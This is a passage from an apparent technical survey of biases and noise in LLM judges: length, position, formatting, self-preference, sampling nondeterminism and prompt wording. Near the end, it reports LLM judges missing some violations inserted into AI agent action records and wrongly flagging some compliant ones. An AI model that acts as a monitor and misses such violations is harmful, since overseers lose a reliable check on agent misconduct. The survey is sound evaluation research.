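Rewriting has a larger effect because the added text looks like content. In JudgeBiasBench, rewriting also shortens the better response while lengthening the worse one, which may remove useful detail. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such an effect comes from length alone. They had a model rewrite the worse responses at about twice the length, and Llama 3.1 8B's error rate as a judge rose from 24.9% to 58.5%. When they cut off the ends of the rewritten responses to restore roughly the original length, the error rate fell to 24.6%. Truncation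 also damages a response, so this check may overstate the role of length.

A judge may prefer longer answers because it is biased towards length or because those answers are more complete. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested these explanations separately with two sets of answer pairs. In one set, the longer answer mostly added filler, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for brevity. In the other set, the shorter answer was a complete answer with about 60% of its text cut off. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so Llama could recognise completeness even though it also rewarded filler.

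### Position effects that cancel out

An average can also hide position bias. Suppose a judge compares $N$ pairs in both orders and never calls a tie. It picks the first response both times in $F$ pairs and the second response both times in $S$ pairs. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{F+S}{N}, \qquad P(\text{first wins}) - 0.5 = \frac{F-S}{2N}$$

If $N$ is 100 and $F$ and $S$ are both 20, the first response wins exactly half the time, so the average position bias is zero even though 40% of verdicts flip. A large average bias, however, requires many flips. The largest average bias that Norman and colleagues measured, 0.192, implies a flip rate of at least 38% if there were no ties.

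In Soumik's results, no judge favoured either position by more than 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the two responses were identical. But on MT-Bench, judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts disagreed raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Qwen2.5-7B judged 100 pairs of Swahili answers in both orders. The better answer won 8 percentage points less often when it came first than when it came second, a fairly small position effect. Yet the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48% of pairs. If none of the changed verdicts involved a tie, the judge must have picked whichever answer came first in 22 pairs and whichever came second in 30.

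KC concludes that the Swahili verdicts depended more on order than on quality. The figures don't establish this, because random error can also make the verdicts differ between orders. The judge was right in 66% of its verdicts. If each verdict had independently had a 66% chance of being right, the two orders would have disagreed on 45% of pairs (2 × 0.66 × 0.34), which isn't far below the observed 52%. Repeat runs in the same order would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

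### Labels made by damaging a good answer

BabelJudge damages a copy of a good reference answer by deleting sentences, shuffling them, changing numbers, removing names or repeating text. The original is better than the copy by construction, so the test needs no human preferences. KC used ten reference answers in each of four languages, with five kinds of damage and two levels of severity. The judge's accuracy was 84% in Hindi, 82% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili.

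This makes it easy to test a judge in languages with few human labels, but the items may not be equally difficult in each language. KC's method for removing names relies partly on capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. The damage is also fairly crude, so a judge that detects it could still miss a subtle factual mistake.

KC combines the measurements into one reliability score:

$$R = (0.6a + 0.4c)(1 - 0.8|\Delta|)(1 - 0.7\max(0, 2v-1))$$

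Here $a$ is accuracy, $c$ is the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, $\Delta$ is the position effect, and $v$ is the share of verdicts that favour a padded answer over the original. The score was 0.71 for Hindi and 0.55 for Swahili, which is below KC's suggested minimum of 0.65. However, the last factor lowers the score only when $v$ exceeds 0.5. Hindi had the highest $v$, at 0.25, compared with 0.075 for English, but it received no penalty and ranked as the most reliable language. These two values of $v$ are based on only 40 verdicts each.

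### Searching for unlisted biases

The tests above start from a list of suspected biases. Lai and colleagues built BiasScope to extend the list automatically. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B, first rewrites worse responses to include biases from an initial list of seven. The judge under test then compares the better and worse responses and explains its verdicts. When it makes a mistake, it has to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher uses this explanation to propose a new bias. The teacher then adds the proposed bias to the worse responses in JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias is added to the list and the cycle repeats.

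Within four cycles, this process found between 14 and 48 biases per judge, with the fewest in Qwen3-8B and the most in Qwen2.5-1.5B. One was a preference for novel information even when it was no better. These biases raised the average error rate across the seven judges on JudgeBench by 6.9 points.

BiasScope probably lists too many biases, because it accepts a bias if errors increase at all. A rewrite with no real effect could pass about half the time by chance. Many of the listed biases may also work partly by making answers longer. On RewardBench, rewriting responses with a mixture of biases raised the error rates of two judges by an average of 20.8 points, but the increase fell to 2.2 points when Lai and colleagues cut the responses back to their original length. These figures suggest that length accounts for most of the effect, although Lai and colleagues treat the remaining increase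 as evidence that length isn't the main cause. Cutting also damages the responses, but the damage seems too small to explain the drop, because cutting the rewrites that targeted length alone brought errors only 2.5 points below the original level.

Lai and colleagues also used BiasScope to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten biased versions of each of 620 JudgeBench pairs and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both answer orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 pairs whose answers were equivalent, leaving 1,178. Four of five strong judges did no better than chance on this benchmark. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of items, and Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%.

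These error rates don't measure how often bias misleads judges in ordinary use, since one judge had already got every item wrong. They also don't separate bias from other causes of error. Qwen3-32B may have failed on some of the original pairs because the questions were hard, and the selection didn't require it to have been right before the edit. GPT-4o was at a further disadvantage because it had written both original answers in 350 of the 620 pairs.

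### Judges that score images and text

LLM judges that score answers about images can fail in ways that text-only tests miss. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models by having them score responses from 1 to 10 before and after a change to the question or the image. Replacing the image with a black rectangle, for example, should lower the score, while slightly altering the image should not change it.

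Two measures compare a judge's score before a change, $y$, with its score after, $\hat{y}$. Bias-Deviation is for changes that should lower the score. It is the average of $\max(0, y-\hat{y})/(y-1)$, excluding responses that started with a score of 1. Bias-Conformity is for changes that shouldn't affect the score, and is the average of $1 - |y-\hat{y}|/\max(y-1, 10-y)$. Higher is better for both. A fall from 8 to 6 gives a Bias-Deviation of 0.29 and a Bias-Conformity of 0.71. Bias-Deviation counts increases in the score as zero, so they don't offset random decreases, and random fluctuations make a judge look more sensitive than it is.

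The models nearly always detected a mismatched question, with an average deviation of 0.98, but the average was only 0.52 for a mismatched image and 0.29 for a black image. When both the question and the image were missing, Gemini 3 Pro's deviation was 0.99 and GPT-5.1's was only 0.20, which is like lowering a score of 8 to about 6.6. Average conformity was between 0.84 and 0.91, which corresponds to changes of about one point.

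Forcing a judge to give a number may exaggerate the problem, since refusing could be the right response to a missing image. Lee and colleagues therefore let three judges abstain and excluded the abstentions. Overall scores changed little, but on the tests with missing inputs, Qwen3-VL-8B's deviation fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Excluding abstentions probably removed many cases that the model had handled correctly, so counting those cases as passes would be fairer.

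### What reduces bias, and at what cost

Telling a judge to ignore a cue can also make it overlook real differences. Zhao and colleagues tested increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. The share of verdicts favoring a worse answer with citations fell from as much as 50.5% to 0%, and the judges still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time. But the stricter prompts also produced ties on pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out a step in the supporting evidence. Human annotators had agreed that the more complete answer was better in 91 of 100 such pairs. Splitting the task into one model call to remove the citations and another to compare the remaining content restored the correct preference in at least 96.5% of verdicts, but required twice as many calls.

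Soumik compared nine strategies on five judges from April to June 2025. The most effective on MT-Bench was a combined strategy that asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, runs each pair in both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. The table shows results before and after applying it.

| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on LLMBar | Preference for longer answers |
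|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |

The MT-Bench gains for Flash and Claude remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The losses on LLMBar come largely from the rule about ties. One answer is always better on LLMBar, so a tie is always wrong, whereas a single run is right about half the time when the verdict depends on order. Running both orders without the longer prompt also lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 11.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning alone worked better on LLMBar, raising Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%.

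Formatting had the largest effect of any cue Soumik tested. With the same content in both answers, four of the five judges preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose by 0.40 to 0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred them by 0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, the first four judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators, one of whom was Soumik. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's preference from 0.68 to 0.49, but the combined strategy raised it to 0.73.

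None of the strategies reduced length bias in every judge. The combined strategy, which produced the best agreement with people on MT-Bench, shifted four of the five judges towards longer answers. A team that chose a strategy by agreement alone could therefore make its judge reward padding more.

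## A judge's preference for its own outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. It is harder to measure than a bias based on answer order or length. A tester can swap two answers or pad one of them, but can't change which model wrote an answer without changing the answer itself. And a judge that often picks its own answers may be right to do so, since a model that judges well may also write well.

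Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's influential early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues object that the study compared a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for other models' text, which mixes bias with real differences in quality.

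Tasks with verifiable answers help separate bias from justified preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was correct. Judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on questions they were bad at.

Even those cases may not show self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a question might accept anyone's wrong answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore compared judges' votes for themselves with their votes for another model in the same situation. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these seem to account for 89.6% of the total self-preference.

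### When a judge says 60% and people say 55%

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 1,000 questions and prefers its own 60% of the time, while people prefer the judge's answers 55% of the time. By the human standard, the judge's answers are slightly better, so bias can't explain all 10 points above an even split. The gap left to explain is the 5 points between the judge's rate and the human rate.

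In a small test, the gap could be due to chance. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the gap's standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 pairs and 1.6 points with 1,000.

Even a reliable gap shows only that the judge prefers these answers more often than people do. The answers may be longer, and the judge may favour length more than people do, so it would prefer them whoever wrote them. A judge from an unrelated model family can help distinguish this from self-preference. If the second judge also prefers these answers 60% of the time, the two judges probably share a bias that people don't. If it prefers them 55% of the time, self-preference becomes more likely.

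A gap of zero wouldn't rule out self-preference either. If the human picks the judge's own answers 55% of the time, a judge with no self-preference that randomly reverses 20% of the human's verdicts would pick them 53% of the time (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2). A judge with that error rate that picked its own answers as often as the human did would be favouring itself by about 2 points.

### The regression in *Play Favorites*

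Spiliopoulou and colleagues handle these problems by modelling the scores. They collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts and had three trained people rate each answer on dimensions such as completeness and correctness. The same nine models then judged all the answers. The score that judge $j$ gives model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on dimension $d$ is

$$\tilde S_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)}[m\neq j,\,F(m)=F(j)] + \eta_d + \epsilon_{idmj}$$

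Here $S_{idm}$ is the average human rating and $\alpha$ is a common baseline. The term $\delta_j$ accounts for how lenient or severe the judge is, $\beta_j$ accounts for how strongly it responds to quality compared with people, and $\eta_d$ accounts for differences between dimensions. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ is the extra score that a judge gives its own answers, $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the extra score it gives other models in its family, and $\epsilon_{idmj}$ is the remaining error.

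In the paper's illustration, $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the other. The comparison holds the human rating fixed, so a judge doesn't look biased just because it writes better answers.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1.0, but a gap that size can affect which of two strong models ranks higher.

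The method assumes that the average human rating captures quality. This is doubtful because agreement among the raters was low (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28), although lopsided ratings partly explain this. If people miss a real difference in quality and the judge notices it, the judge looks biased.

The method also assumes that people and judges share any other preferences, such as for a certain style. The equation has no term for a model that all LLM judges rate higher than people do, so if every judge overrated GPT-4o's style, GPT-4o's $\gamma_j$ would include that effect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly address this by replacing the human ratings with the average scores of one model family's judges, after removing that family's judgements and answers from the data. This gave similar results, as did controlling for length in the regression.

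### Equal-quality pairs without human labels

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human ratings with scores from GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders.

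Self-preference is $\rho - \rho^{\text{null}}$, where $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. The baseline, $\rho^{\text{null}}$, is the share of equal pairs written by other models in which the judge picks a pre-designated answer both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest self-preference, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative, at −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly favoured others.

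The scoring cost only $77.81, but this approach makes two models' preferences the standard of quality. The subtraction also removes less than the paper claims. By definition, the baseline counts each pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for position effects, but a judge that both writes and prefers long answers will still appear to favour itself.

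The results by task are hard to reconcile with the overall results. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored between 0.34 and 0.54 on three task types that make up 86% of the prompts, but only 0.12 overall.

To reduce the bias, Yang, Hu and colleagues had four high-bias judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took each judge's majority verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%.

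### One answer, eight judges

Another approach is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Their main measure is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. The difference averaged 1.22 positions, and all eight models ranked their own answers higher, on average, than the other judges did.

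The table shows four of them. The first two columns are calculated from the paper's win rates and average ranks.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from other judges | Difference | Share of rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
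| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The last column is a misleading measure of bias. It makes Opus look the most biased and the Qwen models look only slightly biased, mainly because Opus wrote the best answers and the Qwen models wrote the worst.

The rank difference also has a weakness, because answers already ranked near the top have little room to rise. The other judges ranked Opus's answers about second, so the difference could be at most about 1, and Opus's was nearly that large. If its answers really were the best, Opus may just have been a more accurate judge than the others. A physician review by Ansari and colleagues could help settle this, but they have not finished it.

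### Reacting to a label

The judges in the medical study favoured their own answers without seeing any names, so they must have been responding to something in the text. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the judge sees a label but has no writing style to recognise. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models wrote none of the text, but a simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

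All ten models first scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without labels. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. But after controlling for each selection's quality and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges whose scores barely varied, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Individual judges varied widely around that average, with some scoring their own selections higher and others lower.

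Chae and colleagues then matched each judge's own selections with others it had scored almost equally, making 40 pairs per judge. The judge saw one selection at a time, labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Each selection appeared under both labels, so half the labels were false.

| Who made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
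|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges scored "own" selections higher and "other" selections lower. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" selections, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" selections.

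The effect also appeared with research proposals that another model had rewritten to reduce differences in style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

These results show that a label alone can bias a judge. They don't rule out a preference for familiar style, because the story task was designed to remove it. They also don't conflict with the medical study, which used model names as labels, because a judge doesn't have to work out whether "your own" refers to itself, as it would with a model name. Hiding authorship therefore removes one source of bias but leaves any preference for familiar text.

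### Favouring related models

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from the same four families, with no judge scoring its own answers. Measured by how much more a judge supported its own family than the other families, bias was 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, but these scores mostly reflected which family wrote better answers.

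Comparing different judges on the same family's answers gives a fairer result. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families got 7.6 points more support from their own judge, and the average difference across the four families was 6.7 points.

Familiarity may explain part of this preference. For each judge, text from its own family was about twice as predictable per word fragment as text from other families. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference.

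Judges don't always favor their own model family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 to judge explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On task accuracy, each judge scored its own family's explanations 0.05 or 0.06 higher than the other judge did. But on description quality, the GPT judge scored GPT's explanations 0.10 lower than the Gemini judge did.

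Models that judge images and text together show similar patterns. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. After standardising the scores by judge and then by caption writer, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions. Models built on Qwen tended to favour each other, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that had inherited parts of its training pipeline.

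The standardised scores show which judge stands out, but not by how much. InternVL2.5-8B's self-preference of 3.02 is close to the maximum possible with 12 judges (3.32), but it could score that high even if its raw scores were only slightly higher than the other judges'.

Models can also be related through training data, and their names may not show this. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a judge favours "student" models trained on data it generated, especially smaller ones.

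### When the judge gets a new version

Two versions of one model can differ greatly in self-preference. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 0.024 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.226. Each version judged its own answers, so the difference may come partly from the answers rather than the judging.

A new version of the judge may also favour different systems, because it writes different answers from its predecessor and new training data can change which text it predicts well. Models trained on the old version's outputs may lose an advantage, while products built on the new version may gain one. Leaderboard rankings could then change even if every system's answers stayed the same.

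A benchmark that reports this bias for each judge version needs answers from that version, related models and unrelated models, along with human labels or verifiable answers. Judges from several families should score the same answers without seeing which model wrote them. The benchmark should report the size of the preference in ordinary score points or win rates, with its uncertainty. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends recording the model versions of both the judges and the systems being evaluated. The same record should include any known links between them through training data.

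After the judge is updated, testers need to collect and label answers from the new version, because the saved ones came from the old version. They should then have both versions score both sets of answers. If the new version scores its own answers higher than the old version scores them, an unrelated judge can help show whether self-preference is the reason.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests using one model family only as a judge, never as a competitor, though it warns that overlapping training data may preserve some bias. Excluding a family is difficult for a leaderboard meant to rank every leading model. A panel of judges from three families reduces the problem, because each family gets a boost from only one judge. If that boost is 6.7 points, averaging the three judges' scores cuts it to about 2.2 points, but systems from families with no judge on the panel would still get no boost.

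## How much a judge disagrees with itself

The same version of a judge often gives different verdicts when it scores the same items twice, so verdicts from two versions can differ even if nothing about the judging has changed. The amount of change between repeat runs of one version is its noise floor. A difference between versions is evidence of judge drift only if it exceeds that floor.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, at first mistook noise for drift. They sent a judge 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then sent identical requests to the same dated model a day later. Only 78 of the 100 rankings matched, which they called "overnight drift". Later they sent the requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so waiting overnight made almost no difference.

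The size of the floor depends on what counts as a change. In the first comparison, the judge's top choice matched in 95 of the 100 cases, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings matched. In half of the altered rankings, only two neighbouring items swapped places. A floor measured on full rankings therefore can't be used to assess a change in top choices.

### Sampling

A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so its verdict can vary from run to run. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that judges' scores had low reliability across runs and were "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

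Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this with 29 questions in ten categories. Each had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times, at the default temperature of 1.0. For each question, Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of pairwise verdicts that differ from the most common one:

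$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

The average was 13.6%, but the instability was concentrated in a few questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions.

Yagubyan writes that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun, but that estimate is probably too low. If a judge picks A in 80% of runs, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The published averages imply that two runs would disagree on 14% to 21% of questions, assuming few ties.

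A majority vote over several runs reduces this noise. Yagubyan drew smaller samples from the 50 trials and checked how often each sample's majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Questions | Trials needed for a 90% match | Trials needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with a flip rate below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with a flip rate of 10% or more | 15 | More than 50 |

According to the abstract, 15 trials are enough for a 95% match on unstable questions, but in the results they reach only 90%. Close questions need many trials because each vote carries little information. If a judge prefers A in 90% of runs, a majority of three votes picks A 97% of the time. If it prefers A in 60% of runs, even eleven votes pick A only 75% of the time.

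The target here is the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong. Voting can't correct a judge whose verdicts are repeatable but biased, as was true of some judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Votes from several judges help less when the judges' errors are correlated.

The exact figures may not apply to other judges. The study used two small OpenAI models that are now old, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the flips may be due to position bias.

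Pointwise scores were noisy too. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points on the 10-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers was less than 0.4 points. Averages over many items are steadier. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the correlation between average scores and the responses' intended level of sycophancy stayed near 0.88. The three levels were easy to rank because they were far apart.

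Similar systems are harder to separate than systems that differ widely. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score the same 200 items per task ten times. The average scores varied little between runs compared with the full range between models, but about as much as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

### Temperature zero

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next word, which should make its verdicts repeatable. In Yagubyan's test, this setting lowered the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

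Some evaluations leave the temperature at its default by accident. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute never set its judge's temperature, so the provider used 1.0. Some borderline items flipped between pass and fail in up to about half of 20 identical runs. Even when Tamba forced the judge to take the most probable word, one or two of seven borderline items still flipped. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so testers can't use this remedy with them.

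Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the remaining variation. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Because the batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same request can produce slightly different numbers at different times.

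A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally probable words a model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Judges that reason at length before giving a verdict are therefore at particular risk of disagreeing with themselves.

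Software that keeps the order of additions fixed reduces the problem but may not remove it. When Zhu and Zhang ran a judge on their own server with such software, repeat rankings agreed 98.7% of the time while the server was quiet, but only 89.3% while it handled eight other streams of requests. This software can also be slow. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required determinism cut a server's total throughput by 56%.

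Zhu and Zhang found that median same-day agreement on full rankings ranged from 74% to 88% across four commercial services. The identifiers that some providers return to mark a server's configuration didn't predict this agreement. DeepSeek's identifier never changed, yet its repeat rankings agreed only 87.9% of the time. Same-day agreement also varied from day to day, ranging from 78.0% to 82.5% over five days at one provider. A team should therefore measure it in the same period as the comparison it wants to make.

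### Wording of the judge's prompt

Rewording a judge's prompt can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan tried two equivalent prompts on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. But Yagubyan didn't check how often the majority differs between two batches of runs under the same prompt, which could also happen by chance.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, make that comparison. Their benchmark has 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions. They ran 25 judges, all but one at temperature 0, and calculated

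$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

where $\text{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings and $\text{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share that get the same verdict when the judge sees the same wording twice. A negative result means that rewording changes more verdicts than a rerun does.

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points when they judged factual accuracy, 4.5 when they judged which response people preferred, and 3.4 when they judged which passage was more relevant. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that only the first two effects were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important. Much of the coherence effect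 came from the five-point scale. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the effect to 7.4 points.

A noisy judge can look insensitive to wording on this measure. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating on every repeat but on only 66.8% of reworded prompts, a drop of 33.2 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, but it was no more stable than Llama when the wording changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose self-agreement on a task is below 90%.

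How a judge receives its items can also raise the noise floor. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated summaries in batches of 50 through an agent framework, its self-agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the judge had become less reliable.

The study includes no OpenAI judges, and nobody independently checked that each pair of prompts asks for the same judgement. If two prompts differ in meaning, a judge's different answers can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which one factuality prompt reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so a judge that answered both prompts correctly looked inconsistent.

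Small prompt edits can also cause outputs to fail a format check. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* uses "prompt-level drift" to mean edits to the tested system's prompt or the judge's prompt that aren't meant to change the task. When the system's prompt only implied the required three-part format instead of stating it, the judges recorded 34 failures out of 48, up from 8, and the mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10.

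Eight of the 34 seem to be the ChatGPT verdicts described earlier, so those failures may have come from the judge's prompt. The paper recommends pinning the prompt and judge versions and never combining scores from different versions of a judge's prompt.

### Synthetic stress tests

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that generates several kinds of stress test. In some tests, a model rewrites responses to reverse the correct verdict. In others, it changes their layout, wording or length but keeps their meaning. Another test repeats items unchanged. People can review the generated items before the judge scores them.

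Four judges were tested on student essays (PERSUADE) and three safety benchmarks. The table shows the judges' average scores on the three benchmarks that included the repeat test.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | Layout changed (three tests) | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 37.5% | 35.0% to 52.5% | 60.0% |
| HarmBench | 68.2% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 71.7% |
| FORTRESS | 83.3% | 72.5% to 82.5% | 57.5% |

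The repeat test gives little support to Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does. On PERSUADE, the judges did about as badly on unchanged essays as on those with a new layout, so the layout may have had no effect. Each score is the share of verdicts that match an expected label, so it depends on accuracy as well as repeatability. That would explain how paraphrased essays could score higher than exact copies. Most tests also had only about ten items, so one item could change a judge's score by about ten percentage points.

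The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, tests whether judges notice edits to records of an AI agent's actions. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 inserted violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 records edited to comply with the rules. These tests took more human work because reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records with inserted violations.

### When two versions disagree on 20% of verdicts

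Suppose an old and a new version of a judge disagree on 20% of verdicts, and each disagrees with itself on 13% when run twice. If the versions behaved identically, they would disagree with each other on about 13% too. A team can attribute at most the remaining 7 points to the version change, and only if nothing else changed.

Those 7 points don't mean that the new version changed its mind on 7% of items. Let $p_k$ be the old version's probability of giving verdict $k$ on an item, and $q_k$ the new version's. Two runs of the old version agree with probability $\sum p_k^2$, two runs of the new version with probability $\sum q_k^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum p_k q_k$. Averaged over items,

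$$\text{excess disagreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2\Big]$$

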